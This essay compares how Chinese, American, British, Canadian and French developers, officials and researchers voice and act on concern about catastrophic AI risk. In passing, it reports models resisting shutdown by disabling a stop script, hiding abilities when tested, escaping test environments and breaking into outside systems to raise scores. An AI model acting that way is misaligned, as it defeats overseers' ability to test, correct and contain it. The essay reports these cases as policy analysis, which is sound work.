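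Three senior scientists profiled by Logogram show how much opinions vary even among people in similar positions. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, which built some of China's first large language models. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that could improve itself, and he has consistently expected AGI around 2045. In 2021 he co-wrote one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. More recently he has said that the right response is to build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. His academy has produced little safety research.

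Zhou Bowen, who proposed the 45-degree line, began discussing safety publicly later than Huang. But researchers at his Shanghai laboratory do some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by the laboratory's attempt to make AI safe by design, because the training method in its main paper looks much like other developers' methods.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University worries for a different reason. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain, and he pointed to bias and to fraud using fake videos. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so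 he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

The three men's concern doesn't follow their AGI forecasts. Huang expected AGI to be two decades away and still signed the letter, while Zhang's worry did not depend on AGI. Zhou has done the most work on safety, although Huang wrote about the danger first. Logogram notes that Chinese scientists avoid contradicting the Party's line but have considerable freedom where the Party has not settled on one. Most of the statements come from speeches and articles for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners.

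One Chinese institution's reasoning fits the capability account. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. By that reasoning, the think tank should give the risk higher priority if it comes to expect loss of control sooner.

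### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada are hard to explain if people worry about dangerous AI systems only after building them. Neither country has a frontier AI company of its own, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government nevertheless hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up AISI, which tests other countries' models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and can complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

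AISI's staff have seen dangerous behaviour first-hand, including Kimi K3's escape from their test environment. A defender of the exposure view can therefore reasonably say that exposure comes from testing a model and doesn't require owning it. But this weakens the argument for speeding up, because a Chinese laboratory could get the same exposure by testing other companies' models.

Canada's concern comes mainly from its scientists. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which AISI provided the secretariat. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio has said that ChatGPT, an American company's product, changed his mind about how soon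 AI might match human abilities. It made him more worried even though Canada was no closer to the frontier than before.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Canada's main developer, Cohere, told the Guardian in 2023 that doomsday warnings distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Cohere sells AI to businesses and is far behind the leading companies. Yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers Cohere's policy, along with those of South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. All three companies had promised to publish such policies when they signed the Seoul commitments, so the policies may not reflect concern about catastrophic risk.

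Canada would seem to be one of the most worried countries in the world if we judged it by Bengio, but one of the calmer ones if we judged it by Cohere. Comparisons between the United States and China have the same problem when they set American executives against Chinese professors, or the reverse. Cohere is the relevant Canadian case for the narrower question of what developers think, and it fits the view that concern follows capability.

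### France

France helps show whether developers behind the frontier remain unconcerned even when nobody discourages them from speaking, because it has a free press, competitive elections and no equivalent of China's internet regulator. The French developer Mistral came last in the index. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down risks from frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but the institute is still urging it to publish a full safety framework. Deference to a government that sets the standards may explain why Chinese signatories have not published frameworks, but it is a weaker explanation in France.

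Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek expected AGI within his lifetime and possibly within two years. Their companies have the two lowest scores in the index. Mensch's low concern may follow from his disbelief in AGI, but DeepSeek's must have some other reason.

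Yann LeCun, the best-known French AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that warnings of an existential threat were "complete B.S." He doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he thinks that even if developers built a more capable system, they could give it goals that keep it under control.

LeCun is poor evidence of a French attitude, because he spent most of his career in the United States and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said this. He is better evidence against the idea that exposure to advanced AI makes people worried about it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton became worried but LeCun did not, although all three understand the technology as well as anyone and he had the resources of one of the world's largest AI companies.

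The French government has also been more interested in building AI than in slowing it down. When it hosted the third in the series of international summits in February 2025, it called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected partly because it thought the declaration didn't address national security enough. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In 2025, some American companies and researchers were evidently more concerned than their government was.

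### Distance and concern compared

The table lists each organisation's distance from the frontier alongside what it or its leaders have said and done. The distances for Mistral and Cohere are rough judgements.

| Organisation | Distance from the frontier | Voiced concern | Acted-on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | At the frontier | High | Best grades, but weaker pause pledges |
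| Google DeepMind | At or near it | High | C, with uneven safeguards |
| xAI | Close behind | High | F |
| Meta | Close behind | Low under LeCun | D+, up from D |
| Z.ai | About 4–7 months | Mixed | D−, but delayed a model's weights |
| DeepSeek | About 4–7 months | Low | F |
| Mistral | Further behind | Dismissive | F |
| Cohere | Further behind | Low | Published a framework |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not competing for it | High | Published a framework and test results |
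| AISI | Builds no frontier models | High | Tests other developers' models |

Among the nine companies in the index, those further from the frontier do less about catastrophic risk. The average score is 2.47 for the two companies at the frontier, 1.33 for the three close behind and 0.74 for the three Chinese companies, while Mistral scores 0.33. Voiced concern is less closely related to distance from the frontier, since xAI's founder sounds as worried as anyone. The pattern disappears once we include organisations that build no frontier models.

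The averages also don't separate a company's distance behind the leaders from its nationality, because the first five companies are American and the rest are not. Only a comparison among the Americans can separate the two, and it covers just five companies. Even if grades were unrelated to capability, the two leading companies would get the top two grades of the five one time in ten. The grades of the three close behind range from 0.65 to 2.01, a wider gap than between any two neighbouring group averages.

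### Why leaders might be more concerned

Even if leading companies are more concerned, being ahead may not be the cause. On the exposure reading, a company's tests reveal dangers and its staff respond. This could well explain why OpenAI and Anthropic invest in safeguards against hacking, an area where their models are especially capable. It explains Google and xAI less well. Both are close enough to the frontier to see much of the same behaviour, yet FAR.AI could break their models cheaply. Gleave adds that a flaw one developer treats as an emergency may not even be on another's list of things to fix. FAR.AI showed those developers the same evidence.

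Another possible explanation is that leading companies have more money to spend on safety work. This might be why Labenz found large Chinese companies doing more of it than startups, but he could not tell whether they could better afford it, had more to lose if they upset the government, or had developed more careful habits. The index scores don't support this explanation. Alibaba and the much smaller Z.ai score almost the same, and in the United States, Google and Meta score lower than Anthropic despite having far larger profits.

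Money may still limit what the smallest companies can do on safety. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. It also says other developers can now use the same methods, which should make catching up cheaper than developing them was.

A common cause could also produce the pattern. People who believed early on that AI would become extremely powerful had reason to invest in it before others did and to fear it. They would tend to be ahead and worried, even if being ahead had no effect on their worry.

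A survey could find much more concern among founders at the frontier even if reaching it made no one more worried, because those who believed in powerful AI early could be more likely both to reach the frontier and to worry. Suppose half of 100 founders are early believers. Of these 50, 40% reach the frontier and 80% are worried. Of the other 50, 10% reach the frontier and 20% are worried. In both groups, founders are equally likely to be worried whether or not they reach the frontier. The frontier then has 20 believers and five others, and 17 of these 25 founders (68%) are worried. Behind it are 30 believers and 45 others, and 33 of these 75 (44%) are worried.

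The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fits this reading well, because their founders were worried before they started the companies. Huang fits it too, since he wrote about self-improving machines three years before his academy opened. Meta also supports it, because the company came close to the frontier with a chief scientist who did not share the early belief, and its success did not change his mind. If the common cause matters most, Chinese companies that catch up for commercial reasons will not become more worried as a result, and Eric Xu's advice to speed up until they can feel the risks would not work.

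DeepSeek does not fit the common-cause reading well. Liang believed in AGI early and invested before most of his Chinese rivals, so under that reading he should be among the most worried founders in China. DeepSeek warns in a paper that agents can be untrustworthy, but it has published no safety framework, and Liang has not joined the American founders in warning of catastrophe. Either early belief in powerful AI does not lead to worry without the writers and arguments that surrounded the American founders, or Liang is worried and does not say so.

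## Whether concern rose in China as its systems improved

Comparing companies at a single date cannot separate the effect of a developer's nationality on its concern from the effect of being behind the frontier. Tracking Chinese AI companies over time avoids part of this problem, because from 2023 to 2026 they kept the same regulator, and most kept the same founders, while their systems improved greatly.

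### What each explanation predicts

If capability level drives concern, concern in China should have risen throughout, even when the lag stayed the same. Developers should also have become worried before officials did, since they see their models first. If the lag drives concern, concern should have risen when the lag shrank and fallen when it grew.

If values are the main cause, concern should change little over three years, because values tend to change over decades. On the institutional account, concern should appear first among people whose job is to voice it, and reach companies once officials signal that they want to hear it. The separability view implies that people will react much more to how widely they see AI used than to how well it scores on benchmarks.

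Chinese systems have clearly become more capable, but they haven't steadily caught up with the frontier. The gap in hacking ability narrowed until July 2026, but in the autumn Chinese models slipped down the rankings, perhaps to nine months behind the frontier. Concern should therefore have risen until the summer of 2026 whether it depends on how capable Chinese systems are or on how close they are to the frontier. Since then, it should have kept rising if it depends on capability and fallen if it depends on closeness to the frontier, so the last few months are the most informative for telling the two explanations apart.

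### Three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Because the same committee issued all three versions, changes in their wording are easier to interpret than changes across a collection of speeches.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, after discrimination and threats to the traditional social order. It describes a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

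The subject had become more prominent a year later, in version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that this version has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control listed first. The committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also acknowledged that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to existential risks one of the most important changes. China Daily summarised the most extreme scenario, which was still hypothetical, as a warning that nobody could rule out future AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free.

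TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of the dangers as already present. The preface states that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and calls for vigilance in case its speed and direction exceed human control. The framework now lists acquiring outside resources without permission among the flaws in models themselves, whereas in 2024 it was listed as a future ethical risk. A box cites industry reports that some models refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them, some hid their abilities when they detected a test, and others broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

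| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of loss of control | Last risk on the list, under ethics | Top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI | Preface, guiding principles and list of model flaws |
| When it might happen | In the future | In the future | Early forms already reported |
| Typical example | A self-aware AI seizing control | A self-aware AI breaking free | A model refusing to shut down |

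The opening principles also changed. In 2024 the committee promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development to this list. But both versions also give priority to developing AI, and version 3.0 calls innovation the "first task". The committee now describes the danger as closer and larger, without saying that China should give up any growth to avoid it. Of the three factors of concern, the capability forecast and the conditional danger have risen, while the weight seems to have stayed the same.

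The document also raises many concerns besides loss of control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points to ideological security, cognitive warfare and cultural diversity, as well as a clause that treats foreign export controls as an inherent AI safety risk. Version 1.0 has a similar clause, so this one does not show a new attitude. Sheehan and Singer add that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control political content, and that the Framework is not binding.

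But it can lead to binding rules quite quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and by October 2025 regulators had put into effect some of the resulting standards, which cover labelling AI-generated content. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

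### Xi's speech and its echoes

Xi Jinping spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment published the official English translation with notes. He calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI so far (Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*).

Xi's speech was mostly an appeal to developing countries and foreign businesses. Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Sheehan's more literal translation, the faster AI develops, the more promptly those measures must improve. This is close to the view that concern should rise with capability, but Xi was talking about AI everywhere and did not tie the danger to how good Chinese systems had become.

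Sheehan warns against assuming that by "loss of control" Xi always meant what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have also used the term for the state losing control of a technology and for industrial machinery malfunctioning. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. But Xi also said that AI must always remain "under human control", which Sheehan regards as the standard, explicit way of referring to humanity's control over AI.

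That phrase predates any powerful Chinese language model. Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Two years later it appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The idea seems to have spread from scholars to the country's top leadership, which fits Logogram's argument that not all Chinese policy originates with Xi.

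The emphasis changed in 2026. In a speech to scientists on 8 July, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

Other officials then repeated his words. The principle on loss of control in version 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same measures in the same order as Xi's speech. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that because AI was developing so fast, countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). A count of official warnings in the second half of 2026 would exaggerate the change, because many of them derive from one speech. The box of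 examples in version 3.0 is better evidence, since someone on the committee had to look for the incidents and decide they mattered.

### Researchers

Some Chinese academics were worried at the start of the period. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by officials and scholars. MIRI, an American research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they cannot show how common such views are, but they do show when some were expressed. In July 2023 Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. At the same meeting China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

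In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, three prominent figures at Tsinghua joined Western scientists in warning of an irreversible loss of human control (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2024). They were the computer scientist Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

By June 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association was China's counterpart to Britain's AISI. MIRI names Yao, Xue and Zeng among the Association's leaders. All three had voiced their concern before it existed, so it shows that people with these views had gained an official platform, but not that anyone had become more worried. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

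The number of papers is better evidence of a broad change. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, the number of papers added each month to Concordia AI's database of Chinese work on frontier safety rose from a couple in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. If those figures are taken as 2 and 55, output grew about 27-fold, doubling roughly every seven and a half months over three years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting figure because it is so small. If the true number in 2023 was 4, output grew about 14-fold.

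General growth in AI research cannot easily account for the rise in Chinese safety papers. Even if Chinese researchers published three times as many AI papers over the period, safety's share of them would still have grown about ninefold on the first estimate and almost fivefold on the second. But publishing a safety paper does not show that a researcher is worried about AI risk. A student may choose the subject because it is new or fashionable abroad. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes technical research on frontier safety as a relatively new field in China, and new fields often grow quickly from almost nothing.

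Improvements in Chinese models may also have led to more safety papers without making anyone more concerned. A university laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it for deception or self-copying more thoroughly than it could test a closed American system. Researchers had more to study as the open models became capable enough to deceive a tester.

### Companies

Companies were the last to act. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) portrays the Chinese industry's record as poor until the autumn of 2026. It cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The figure covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the rate changed over time.

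Several companies acted in the following weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent tests of frontier risks, and Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to do so. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its new flagship and did not publish the weights of the more powerful version, though it may also have withheld them to sell access.

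DeepSeek's level of concern is hard to judge. The paper that Liang Wenfeng co-wrote describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy", but an agent can be untrustworthy simply by making mistakes, so the word falls well short of a warning of catastrophe. DeepSeek's decision to pay an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control is stronger evidence, because that assessment is explicitly about a catastrophic risk. AISI had already tested V4 Pro by July, so if DeepSeek commissioned the assessment in the autumn, it came too late to affect the original release.

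Moonshot offers the best support for the idea that developers worry after seeing danger in their own systems. The company released Kimi K3 in July, around the time of the Shanghai conference. According to the Korea Times, the American company Frontier Security reported that the model had exploited a loophole in its test environment. In October, Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The order of events fits that idea, but outsiders made the discovery public, and Moonshot has not said publicly that the incident led to the limits.

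In October Tencent disclosed an incident of its own, in which AI agents it used to test other developers' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers had found agents linked to Tencent's cloud service seeking information from Amap, a mapping service that Alibaba owns. Tencent said that its own models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting (Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*).

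The incident probably does not explain how Tencent trained Hy4, which it released on 4 November. The company filtered the training data to remove material on breaking into systems, but kept material on finding and fixing flaws. It would have had to make much of that choice before or during training, and a preview was already public in late August, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Tencent may have known about the agents' behaviour earlier than it admitted, but hacking by American models was already in the news and could have prompted the choice instead.

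Tencent also took these precautions without finding that Hy4 was dangerous. Its tests found no sign of higher risk in hacking and no meaningful help with harmful biology, though the filtered data may be one reason for that. Tencent conceded that Hy4 trailed the best closed models at several tasks, including improving AI models. It planned to publish the weights, so the precautions it built in beforehand mattered more. A developer can evidently act on the risk even when it is behind the frontier and considers its own model safe.

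### The record beside level and lag

| Period | Chinese systems | State | Researchers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First chatbots | Call at the UN for a stop button | About two safety papers a month | Few safety reports |
| 2024 | Trailing by about seven months | Loss of control comes last in version 1.0 | Three Tsinghua figures warn of extreme risks | Z.ai signs the Seoul commitments |
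| 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 scores 139 on Epoch's index, hacking lag of 6–10 months | Version 2.0 adds emergency controls | The Association is active | Companies renew safety pledges |
| First half of 2026 | Kimi K2.6 scores 152, open models about four months behind | Rules on AI agents | 50–60 papers a month | Five of ten large companies have published a safety evaluation |
| Second half of 2026 | Better models, but the lag may be growing | Xi's speech and version 3.0 | Tsinghua opens a safety hub | Tencent's system card, outside tests and limits on hacking |

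Concern rose in all three groups as Chinese systems improved, which the level explanation predicts. But the order doesn't fit that explanation, because officials and academics were warning about loss of control in 2023, when Chinese models were still weak, and the companies, which knew those models best, acted last.

The Chinese companies also acted at a much higher capability level than their American counterparts had. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. DeepSeek had passed GPT-4's score by January 2025, almost two years before Tencent published its system card for Hy4.

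The lag explanation fits the evidence less well. It fits the period up to July 2026, when the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, but it predicts that companies would relax in the autumn as they fell further behind, and they took their most visible steps then. The explanation could still be right, because a system card takes months to prepare and Tencent's may reflect how close the race looked in the summer. The evidence that the gap widened is also thin. If Chinese companies are still about as cautious in the middle of 2027 and still nine months behind, the time needed to prepare a system card will no longer explain their caution.

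A version of the lag explanation can also be applied to the state. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the balance between control and growth in Chinese policy has shifted in cycles, along with how capable China believes it is relative to others. If leaders tighten control when they feel China has caught up, the success of DeepSeek's R1 could help to explain the stronger wording of 2025. This pattern does less to explain why TC260 published its strongest warning yet in September 2026, when Chinese models were losing ground, although officials may not yet have noticed the decline shown in the rankings.

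Slow-moving values cannot explain such quick changes in research and company practice, but they could explain what stayed the same, including the priority on innovation.

### Other causes

American incidents almost certainly influenced version 3.0. TC260 names no companies, but its example of a model that broke into an outside system to raise its test score closely matches the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models escaping test environments and attacking real systems. Chinese officials were reacting to the behavior of the world's most capable models, regardless of which country had developed them.

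The attack explains Xi's speech much less well. He spoke on 17 July, and OpenAI's report on the incident says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Earlier American news, including the release of Mythos in the spring, could have influenced him, but no American incident of 2026 can explain the first two versions of the Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes version 2.0 to faster technical progress than expected, as models turned into agents and small open models became easier to use.

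Wider use of AI probably also raised concern. The agent software OpenClaw was briefly a craze among ordinary people in China, and the government issued a security warning within weeks. The May 2026 rules also cover agents that companies and consumers were already using. This is what the separability view predicts, although it does not explain a preface about AI that improves itself.

Foreigners helped to spread the arguments. In April 2026 three American policy specialists presented the argument about loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, and discussed it privately with officials and industry figures (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, in *Ahead of Beijing*). Version 1.0 had come out 19 months earlier, so their audiences already knew the subject.

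Foreign influence on research is easier to see. The Cognitive Revolution describes many Chinese safety papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western ones, on subjects such as AI systems that copy themselves or behave differently when they detect a test. Speakers at the Tsinghua hub's launch named centres in Berkeley and London as examples to follow. Much of the growth in papers may therefore come from Chinese researchers joining an international field, regardless of how capable China's own systems are.

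Signals from Beijing may have prompted the companies' behaviour in the autumn. Xi had spoken in July, version 3.0 of the Framework came out in September, and officials then announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use. A company that expects a law has good reason to show it is responsible before officials draft the details. But the July attack, the new Framework and the planned law all came within about five months, while customers were growing more afraid of hacking, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most.

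Some of the change may also come from a general loss of confidence in AI. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fears of unemployment have shot up in China over the past two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. People can fear for their jobs without thinking that AI will escape human control, but officials who no longer assume that AI will turn out well may be more open to warnings about both.

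### Why founders still say less

None of this explains why Chinese officials and academics voice more concern than the founders of AI companies. Tang Jie of Z.ai is a partial exception. He recently said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world", though his own company is pursuing such systems. No other Chinese founder is known to have said as much.

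Chinese officials have a reason to warn about AI because, as Thorbecke points out, the Communist Party has little to gain from autonomous machines that might weaken its control. Professors can build careers on studying catastrophic risk, while founders who talk about it may frighten customers and prompt tighter rules. But some American founders warn about catastrophe despite similar commercial risks.

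Companies may instead be expressing concern through state documents. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements, and according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), companies also helped to research and draft version 3.0. An engineer worried about agents that refuse to shut down could have put that concern into a national document without giving an interview. The documents do not record who proposed which passage, so the companies could equally have tried to soften the warnings.

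Xi's speech has made it easier to test whether Chinese founders keep quiet about catastrophic risk because they fear contradicting Beijing. Since July 2026, a founder who warns that AI could escape human control has been able to quote the country's leader. Five months is a short time for habits to change, but if founders are still silent after another year or two, that fear will be a poor explanation.
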